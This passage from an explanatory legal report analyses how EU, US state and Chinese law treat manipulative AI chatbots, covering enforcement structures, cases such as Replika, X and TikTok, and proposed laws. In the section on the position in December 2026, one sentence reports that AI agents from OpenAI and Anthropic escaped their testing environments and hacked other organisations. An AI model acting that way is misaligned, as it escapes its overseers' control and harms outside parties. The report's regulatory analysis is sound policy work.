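| An AI feature inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A chatbot that a bank provides to its customers as part of its financial services | National authority |
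| A chatbot that an EU institution puts into service for its own use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Two companion apps that send lonely users identical messages can have different supervisors if one company trained its own model and the other, a start-up, rents one. A national authority is the first to decide any question about "significant harm" in the start-up's app.

ChatGPT falls under the AI Office for two reasons. The first is that OpenAI makes both the model and the app. The second is that on 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of services under stricter Digital Services Act supervision, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

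For services on that list, the risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires are the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. But the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation says an authority may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This could matter a great deal in a manipulation case, where the best evidence is often a company's own experiments on what keeps users talking. If DSA investigators obtain those experiments, the AI Office may have to request them again under its own powers.

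The AI Office can demand documents, inspect business premises in the EU, question staff, and order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain how it works. If a company does not comply, the office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Before finding an infringement, the office must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering.

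The duty to publish decisions covers fines, binding commitments, and decisions that close a case because there are no grounds for finding an infringement. A decision clearing a persuasive chatbot could be as useful to other developers as a fine, since it would show them something the AI Office considers lawful. But the AI Office does not have to publish its reasons for never opening an investigation.

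### Complaints and disagreements between countries

Any person or organisation can complain to the AI Office about a system the Office supervises. According to PPC Land, complainants must say where the incident occurred, describe the alleged breach in detail and give a name and contact details. People who work with the provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A third channel, for companies that build products on somebody else's model, covers only breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, not Article 5. Complaints about systems the AI Office does not supervise go to national authorities.

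Manipulation is hard to complain about because people who have been influenced covertly may not know it. Relatives or consumer groups may notice the harm, but they can seldom describe the technique. An employee who has seen the internal test results can identify both the harm and the technique, so the whistleblower tool may be more useful than complaints for enforcing Article 5(1)(a).

A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but it cannot take over the case. The AI Office must reply within four months, either confirming that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.

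For systems under national supervision, Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out what happens when a problem crosses borders:

1. A national authority finds that a system breaks the rules and orders the company to correct this, within fifteen working days at most.
2. If the company does not do so, the authority restricts or withdraws the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
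3. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have 30 days to object in an Article 5 case. For other breaches they have three months.
4. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures too.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company. In an Article 5 case, it decides within 60 days of the notification whether the measure was justified. If it was, the other countries must follow it. If it wasn't, the first country must withdraw it.

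The fourth step gives a lot of influence to whichever authority acts first. If the Irish authority decided that emotional dependence on a companion app is significant harm, and nobody objected within 30 days, that reading could be enough to remove the app from the whole EU market. No other authority would have to explain why it agreed. If there were an objection, the question would go to the Commission, which wrote the Guidelines and is likely to apply them. The company could then challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

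### National authorities and their guidance

Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the two authorities the Act requires, a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both. Twelve had partly completed the process or had legislation pending, and six had designated neither. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name a market surveillance authority.

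The situation appeared to have improved by 1 September. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and found 41 market surveillance authorities. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still had no defined structure. However, the map includes authorities that appear in national legal texts but not yet on the Commission's lists, and a single country can have several, so the count doesn't mean that nearly twenty countries caught up over the summer.

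Denmark shows how uncertain such counts are. On 6 August, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor. Cabas Arráiz's map, however, does not include Denmark among its undefined cases. B.T. may have meant only the new transparency rules, which its article describes.

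About two thirds of the countries on the map divide enforcement among existing regulators, such as data protection agencies, financial supervisors and telecoms regulators. This brings in people who know the industries, but makes regulators more likely to interpret the ban differently. A financial supervisor, for example, has long experience judging whether a loss is serious for a customer, but much less experience judging whether an attachment to a chatbot is serious.

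National guidance on the manipulation bans began before the Commission's. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) opened a consultation on manipulative, deceptive and exploitative AI systems, to prepare for supervising the bans. It asked for examples and for views on how to interpret the bans' criteria. Such a consultation shows developers which questions an authority finds difficult, but not how it will answer them. The German regulator's web page, by contrast, follows the Guidelines.

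National authorities have limited room to depart from the Commission's guidance. The Act lets them give advice, particularly to smaller companies, but they should take that guidance into account where appropriate. Member states must also consider the Commission's guidelines when they set and implement their rules on penalties. An authority could still explain in more detail what it regards as significant harm.

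### The position in December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, no investigation or decision under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) was publicly known. No national court appears to have ruled on either ban or asked the Court of Justice to interpret it, but this is less certain because a lower court's ruling in one of 27 countries can easily go unnoticed.

The AI Act's first prominent enforcement matter concerns hacking, not persuasion. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but that the Commission had so far "only sent requests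 for information". The possible fine is up to 3% of yearly sales, less than half the maximum for a breach of Article 5.

The absence of cases is weak evidence about the manipulation bans. The main powers had existed for only four months, and the AI Office does not have to announce when it opens an investigation, so one could be under way. The office also has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Uuk. Uuk adds that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act as inadequate.

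The AI Office has another way to deal with manipulation by the most advanced models. Their providers must address risks of large-scale harm, and the Commission's August announcement includes "harmful manipulation" among those risks. The AI Office can ask whether a provider assessed and reduced the risk properly, without having to show that a particular technique impaired anybody's decision or was likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is lower than under the ban, but the case would be much easier to prove. If the AI Office prefers this route, it could do much to curb manipulative chatbots without ever explaining what "purposefully manipulative" means.

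The Commission's next review of the list of bans is due in 2026. In its first review, it postponed a fuller assessment until authorities had more experience with the bans. It asked them to consider, based on their own cases, whether Article 5 is adequate, but they have had almost nothing to report on the manipulation bans.

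## What have European regulators decided about manipulative design under other laws?

No authority has publicly applied the AI Act's manipulation bans to a product. Under older laws, however, European regulators have fined the developer of a companion chatbot, accepted commitments from the developer of a general-purpose one, and fined or investigated several social networks. The case against the social network X is the only one of these in which a regulator formally found that a company's design deceived its users. The two chatbot cases were about personal data, age checks and warnings.

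### Why regulators use other laws

Regulators have relied on other laws partly because those laws took effect earlier. EU consumer law has applied since 2007, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) to the largest platforms since 2023. A regulator worried about a chatbot in early 2023 had no AI Act to apply, and the main powers for enforcing the Act's bans date only from August 2026.

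The other reason is that none of the older laws requires an authority to prove that a practice meets the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. For example, an authority can establish a GDPR breach by showing that a company had no legal ground for using people's data, regardless of what its chatbot wrote to them.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to the AI Act's ban. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the DSA's preamble, an interface can do this "either on purpose or in effect".

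Article 25 has two large gaps, though. It covers only online platforms, meaning services that publish their users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. A companion app in which one person chats privately with a bot usually isn't an online platform. The Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and that classification subjects it to the DSA's rules on large-scale risks but not to Article 25. The article also excludes any practice that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. Since consumer law covers most of what a business does to sell things, Article 25 probably matters most where a design misleads users about something other than a purchase.

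*The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, found no EU law specifically on AI companions, though the AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR may apply to them. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) expects all the existing laws to be hard to enforce against companions. The harm happens in private conversations, often when people use a product in ways its developer did not officially intend, and it affects some users much more than others.

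How easily a violation can be proved influences which cases regulators bring. Anybody can check whether a sign-up page asks for the user's age, but an investigator needs chat logs and some psychology to show that a bot exploited somebody's loneliness. The decisions so far therefore reflect what regulators can prove more than what worries them.

### Replika: age checks and personal data

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companion chatbot Replika to suspend its service in Italy. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, lets users design an avatar and talk to it. Luka has marketed this "virtual friend" as good for their emotional wellbeing. The Garante cited specific risks to children, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The Garante was also concerned about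 emotionally fragile users, because the app was meant to affect their mood.

That concern is close to the one behind Article 5(1)(b), but the final decision of 10 April 2025 rested on other grounds. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* summarises the findings:

- Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data through Replika.
- Its privacy policy fell short of the GDPR in several respects.
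- Until the same date it had no age checks at all, although it stated that minors could not use the service.
- The age checks it introduced later still had flaws.

The Garante fined Luka EUR 5 million. It also issued a compliance order, according to *AI*, a case summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. No court ruling on the fine seems to have been reported.

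The decision does not clarify what "manipulate" means. Luka could have met the Garante's objections without changing what Replika says to lonely adults, by checking ages properly, establishing a legal basis and rewriting its privacy policy.

The Garante might have gone further in its Replika decision. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, and EDPB guidance treats deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities as unfair. A data protection authority could argue that a companion app processes data unfairly if it uses what a man has told it about his divorce to keep him talking. The summaries of the decision don't include this argument, perhaps because the Garante had easier ones to make.

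### DeepSeek: warnings about false output

In June 2025 the Italian competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It suspected that the company did not warn users clearly and prominently enough that its chatbot can hallucinate. Under the rules on misleading practices, a business may not leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, which here included the decision to use DeepSeek instead of another chatbot.

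DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to find. The AGCM made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case. It imposed no fine and did not decide whether the earlier warnings had broken the law.

The case is still useful to other developers because the exception for hallucination in the European Commission's Guidelines depends partly on whether the provider has properly informed users about the system's limitations. The Commission doesn't describe what a proper warning looks like, but DeepSeek's commitments are an example that one consumer authority found sufficient. The commitments don't clarify the rest of the exception, such as the safeguards against false output.

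These decisions also don't settle when false output counts as a deceptive technique. The AGCM treated hallucination as a defect that customers should know about. It did not allege that the chatbot's false statements steered anybody towards a particular decision.

### X: a checkmark that deceived users

A blue checkmark on Twitter used to mean that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. After Elon Musk bought the platform, now called X, in 2022, anyone could get the checkmark by paying for a subscription. The European Commission concluded that this deceived users, because X presented accounts as verified without meaningfully checking who owned them.

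On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X EUR 120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The fine covered three breaches, but only one, X's use of checkmarks, concerned deception. The others were a poorly functioning public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted access to public data. X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches.

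This decision says more about "deceive" than any other in this area. The Commission did not object to the sale of checkmarks as such, and the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users. The breach was to suggest that verification had taken place when it had not. Three things follow from this:

1. A small symbol can deceive people without a single false sentence, if they reasonably understand it to mean something that is no longer true.
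2. Openness elsewhere does not necessarily help. X had announced publicly that the checkmark was for sale, but somebody who sees it next to a stranger's name may not know that.
3. The Commission relied on users' increased exposure to scams and impersonation. It did not have to trace particular losses to the checkmark.

The nearest chatbot equivalent to X's checkmark is a false claim about status, such as a wellbeing app displaying a "clinically approved" badge without any clinical approval, or a bot introducing itself as a licensed therapist. The Commission's reasoning is harder to apply to a companion chatbot that tells a user it will be sad if he logs off. That claim may be false, but it works mostly through guilt, and the Commission had no reason to define "manipulate" in a case about deception.

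The X decision also doesn't address how much of a chatbot's behaviour counts as its "interface". The case concerned a checkmark, a fixed element that looks the same to everybody, while a chatbot writes new sentences for each user. The DSA forbids operating an interface deceptively as well as designing one that way, so a regulator could try to apply this to conversation.

The decision would help an authority prove only one of the conditions under the AI Act. The Commission's Guidelines define a deceptive technique partly by its effect, and the checkmark would probably meet that part of the definition if an AI system had awarded it. The authority would still have to prove distortion and harm.

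The finding stands for now. In July 2026, the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to remedy the infringements (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026; MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission intends to defend the fine. If the judges rule on the checkmark and not just on procedure, their judgment will probably be the first on what "deceives" means in Article 25.

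### TikTok and addictive design

The European Commission has dealt with addictive design mainly under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). These require very large platforms and search engines to assess the serious risks arising from their services, including risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Commission therefore asks whether a company assessed and reduced the risk, which is easier to establish than whether it manipulated anyone.

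The first such case to close concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, suspecting that TikTok had launched the reward programme without properly assessing how addictive it might be. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with a similar one. As in the DeepSeek case, the regulator closed the case without finding an infringement.

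The case about TikTok's main app is larger and began two months earlier, in February 2024. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm this could cause. The Commission said the app constantly rewards users with new videos, which puts them on "autopilot" and weakens their self-control. It considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and suggested design changes, such as switching off endless scrolling after a while and enforcing breaks at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

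Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer, so they don't yet decide the case. In early November 2026, Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* still listed TikTok and Meta as under investigation over addictive features. The Commission is also examining such features in proceedings against Snapchat, according to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A final decision against TikTok would not have to use the word "manipulate", but the Commission's account of autopilot and weakened self-control is close to what the AI Act calls impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also resembles "temporal manipulation", one of the Commission's examples of a subliminal technique.

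The evidence the Commission cited against TikTok may matter more than the terms it used. It criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A chatbot provider could track the same signs as evidence of unhealthy dependency, for which the Guidelines offer no measure. ChatGPT is now also subject to Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI has a reason to track these signs even if nobody applies the AI Act's ban.

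### Grok: an investigation about images and risk

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform, which users had been asking to undress people in photographs. The case again concerns Articles 34 and 35. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and that X has to submit a special risk assessment of Grok. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommendation systems to include Grok's effect on them.

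More than ten months later, there was still no decision. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026), writing on 3 December, cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X had by then published three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

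The case is sometimes mentioned alongside the AI Act's manipulation bans, but it will not clarify them because the Commission has concluded that the bans do not cover such images.

The Grok case could still affect manipulation cases indirectly, by settling whether a platform's risk assessments must cover its built-in chatbot. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its assessments. If the Commission agrees, a social network that builds in a companion chatbot will have to assess whether the bot makes users dependent, along with the risks of its feed. Vergnolle also sees the case as a test of the Commission's resolve. If the Commission can't obtain meaningful consequences when the content is so plainly illegal, she doubts that it will do better on disputed matters such as addictive design.

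### Would an AI Act authority have to follow these decisions?

None of these decisions would bind an authority that applies Article 5. Each regulator interpreted a law other than the AI Act, and its orders bind only the company concerned. The DSA forbids national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter, but that rule would not cover an AI Act case about another product.

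The practical influence of these decisions would vary. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which decided the X case, so it would need to justify giving "deceptive" a much narrower meaning in the AI Act than "deceives" has in the DSA. A national authority has more freedom. For instance, it could treat the Replika decision as evidence of what Luka did, but the decision contains no interpretation of manipulation for it to adopt or reject.

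A General Court judgment on the checkmark would carry more weight than any of the regulators' decisions. But a chatbot provider could argue that a definition developed for platform interfaces under the DSA, which has no harm threshold, should not decide a case under the AI Act, where the fine can reach 7% of turnover. The word "deceive" will probably have much the same core meaning in both laws, but conduct that breaches the DSA may not breach the AI Act.

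### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces beyond platforms. It would repeal the UCPD and re-enact most of it as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the explanatory memorandum, the UCPD predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases.

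Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording follows Article 25 of the DSA but drops the restriction to platforms and the exception for practices that consumer law covers. The ban would therefore apply to a companion app or to ChatGPT.

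| | DSA, Article 25 | Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Online platforms | Any trader with an online interface | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| Must there be significant harm? | No | No | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Is there a list of designs that are always forbidden? | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine as a share of worldwide turnover | 6% | 6%, if the Commission enforces it | 7% |
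| Status in December 2026 | In force | Proposal | In force |

The list would make part of the standard work like a set of rules. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 practices that would always be forbidden, ten of them dark patterns. One is presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. This would probably cover a chatbot that calls a user foolish for declining a premium subscription, and nobody would have to prove that the user changed his mind. The Commission could add more dark patterns to the list without asking legislators to amend the law.

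Two other changes would matter for chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. An authority could then treat an extra hour with a companion chatbot as a transactional decision without an analogy to the supermarket in Trento. They also note that a consumer's personal circumstances could make him vulnerable, whatever his age or health. The lonely forty-year-old whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out might count as vulnerable if his situation was serious enough to impair his judgement.

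According to Stanciuc, services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. Punto Informatico reported that a draft journalists saw two days before publication also had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. An off switch is easier to verify than the absence of manipulation, but it protects only people who notice they have a problem and want to solve it.

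The proposal's rules for AI shopping agents, in Articles 26 and 27, mainly concern users' control over the agents. Users would choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none.

After OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertisements in ChatGPT, Goutbeek called for restrictions on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. But the proposal's advertising rules only ban profiling minors and using especially sensitive data, such as health data, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A chatbot could not use a user's diagnosis to target advertisements, but it might be able to use his loneliness.

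### A separate proposal for children

The Commission's most specific text on emotional manipulation by chatbots is a different proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small and very small firms would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards.

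This would remove most of the obstacles in the AI Act. An authority would not have to identify a manipulative technique, show a changed decision or prove significant harm. But "emotional dependencies" would be as open to interpretation as the terms it replaces. Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, and a provider would have to predict before release whether months of such messages will make a child dependent. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

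Article 14 pairs this standard with a provision much closer to a rule. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A developer can test whether a chatbot complies in an afternoon. But memory also helps a chatbot comfort a child who had a bad day at school, and the safety exception preserves only part of that benefit.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, because the Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate both, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only twelve months after it enters into force. Until then, a regulator that wants to stop a companion chatbot from manipulating adults has to choose between the AI Act, which has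 a high threshold, and older laws written with shops, databases and social networks in mind.

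## How do laws in US states and China draw the line?

Texas legislators started with the EU's ban on manipulation but dropped it within three months. Other US states and China instead prohibit companion chatbots from doing particular things, such as making a child feel guilty for ending a conversation. This narrower wording makes it clearer to developers in advance what is prohibited, but it leaves out manipulation that Article 5(1)(a) could cover.

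### Texas: from the EU's wording to three named harms

On 23 December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed *H.B. No. 1709*, a general AI bill modelled on the EU AI Act. Its manipulation clause, section 551.051, copied the Act's Article 5(1)(a) almost word for word, from "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to "significant harm". A neighbouring clause was broader than Article 5(1)(b). It added race, religion, sex and national origin to the list of characteristics and required only "harm". *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), an opinion article published by Bloomberg Government, warned that the bill would impose the strictest state-level AI restrictions in the country.

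Capriglione filed a replacement on 14 March 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. As filed, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* still had a clause headed "Manipulation of human behavior to circumvent informed decision-making", but the clause now only forbade AI systems to intentionally use deceptive trade practices. Legislators later removed that clause too. The removal probably changed little, since the state's consumer law already forbids deceptive trade practices, with or without AI.

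The remaining provision is section 552.052 of the enacted *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" physically harm themselves, harm someone else or engage in criminal activity.

| | HB 1709 (never passed) | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Any |
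| Behaviour the system must not cause or encourage | Any changed decision that leads to significant harm | Self-harm, harm to others, crime |
| Does an unintended effect count? | Yes | Probably not |
| Must harm happen or be likely? | Yes | No |
| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Highest penalty for one violation | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The clause Texas enacted avoids nearly every term that causes trouble in the EU, so a Texas court doesn't have to decide what a manipulative technique is, whether it appreciably impaired a decision, or how much harm is significant. But the clause also leaves out most financial harm and all emotional dependence. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that deliberately manipulates a pensioner into a ruinous but legal investment.

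### What "intentionally aims" requires

The intent requirement narrows the Texas ban even more than the list of harms does. The Act doesn't define "intentionally", but a court might borrow the meaning from Texas criminal law, under which a person acts intentionally if their conscious objective or desire is to cause a result. Few companies want their users to die, and the company behind Eliza, the chatbot in the Belgian suicide case, presumably wanted its user to keep talking. The Texas clause would therefore probably not apply to it.

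A prosecutor might have more success against a company that learned its chatbot was encouraging self-harm and left it unchanged, but would still have to show that the company aimed for this result, not just that it knew. The Act also gives courts conflicting instructions: they should construe it broadly to protect people from reasonably foreseeable risks, but not in a way that adversely affects free speech.

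One of the Act's defences fits poorly with the intent requirement. A company is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through user feedback, adversarial testing or certain other routes, but it is unlikely to discover through testing something it was doing on purpose. The defence makes more sense if the legislators had unintended behaviour in mind, or if they wrote it for the whole chapter without considering each ban. The version Capriglione filed protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. The enacted version drops the requirement to cure, so read literally it protects a company that finds the problem and does nothing, though a court would probably resist that reading.

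### Enforcement in Texas

Only the state attorney general can enforce the ban, apart from extra sanctions that state agencies may impose on businesses they license. The procedure has four steps:

1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website.
2. The attorney general may demand information from the company, such as descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, outputs and safeguards.
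3. If he concludes that the company broke the law, he sends a written notice and must wait 60 days. He can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies where necessary.
4. If it doesn't, he can ask a court for an injunction and a penalty.

The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Act does not specify whether a thousand harmful messages count as one violation or a thousand, which matters far more to a large company than the amount of each penalty.

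Users can't sue under the Act. One critic quoted in the Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) said that such laws would be effective only if citizens could sue. Private lawsuits would also produce published rulings on what "intentionally aims" means. The attorney general does not have to publish his notices, so a violation that a company cures in time may leave no public record. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much enforcement there has been since January 2026, and other developers learn nothing from cases that leave no record.

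### California and New York: reminders instead of a ban

The next group of laws covers only chatbots, mostly companion chatbots. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed some of the almost 100 chatbot bills introduced that year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which followed in January 2026, requires a similar protocol on suicide and requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours.

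A developer can check a three-hour timer in minutes, but neither law forbids manipulation as such. An early version of SB 243 came close. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed this requirement before passage. The engagement standard was very broad, since a chatbot encourages engagement whenever it asks a good question. Legislators could have kept only the part about unpredictable rewards, which was much more specific.

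Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence", 2026) compares these two laws with China's draft rules. She argues that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China, in her view, starts from users' vulnerability and tries to build social values into the design. Her description of the American approach fits New York's and California's laws fairly well, but not the laws that two other states have since passed.

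### Washington and Oregon: a list of techniques

Washington and Oregon both enacted companion chatbot laws in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an operator must take "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" if it knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The Act lists eight such techniques, most of which a tester could recognise from a transcript.

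| Technique in the Washington Act | Can a tester recognise it from a transcript? |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Yes |
| "Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Partly: "excessive" is a matter of degree and "designed" concerns purpose |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership | Mostly |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account | Yes |
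| Outputs "designed to promote isolation" from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot, or similar dependence | Partly |
| Encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults | Yes |
| Discouraging breaks | Yes |
| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going | Yes |

The Act still contains open terms. The word "including" before the list means that other techniques can count if they cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship. "Reasonable measures" is also open, and legislators added it after the bill was introduced. The original bill, Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, required operators to prohibit the techniques and listed only three. Legislators later expanded the list and softened the duty to one of taking reasonable measures. The softer duty suits language models, because no developer can guarantee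 that a chatbot will never produce a particular kind of sentence. It also resembles the duty of care in the European Commission's Guidelines, except that Washington's is in the law itself.

Shortly before Washington's companion chatbot bill passed, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, said in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that it would make compliance "a guessing game". One objection was that the bill does not explain what an operator must do to find out a user's age. The enacted text does not explain this either, which is a serious gap because knowledge of the user's age triggers most of these duties. The foundation also wanted objective requirements based on concrete product features. Washington's law comes reasonably close to that for most of the eight techniques.

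Oregon's SB 1546 likewise bars chatbots from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's law has no comparable ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) says Oregon defines companion chatbots more narrowly than the other two states, by their behavior rather than their capabilities.

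Users can sue in all three states. In Washington, they sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists statutory damages (a fixed sum that a user can claim without proving a loss) for Washington, but the state's chatbot law sets no such sum.

These rules on manipulation protect only minors, partly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of that exception. The commission also found documented emotional harm among adults, and it recommends rules on design features to protect all users from the most extreme harms.

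### China: a broad ban with detailed duties

China combines both approaches. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 and issued the final version jointly with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction", and they apply to users of all ages.

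Article 8 contains the broad bans. A provider must not "use emotional manipulation or other means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions", in the English version from Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). This ban applies only if the decision also harms the user's legitimate rights and interests, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

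The Chinese ban is wider than the EU's because the harm doesn't have to be significant. But the manipulation has to lead to an unreasonable decision, not just a changed one as in the EU's test. This clause therefore doesn't protect someone whom a chatbot manipulates into a sensible decision, and an official has to judge what is sensible.

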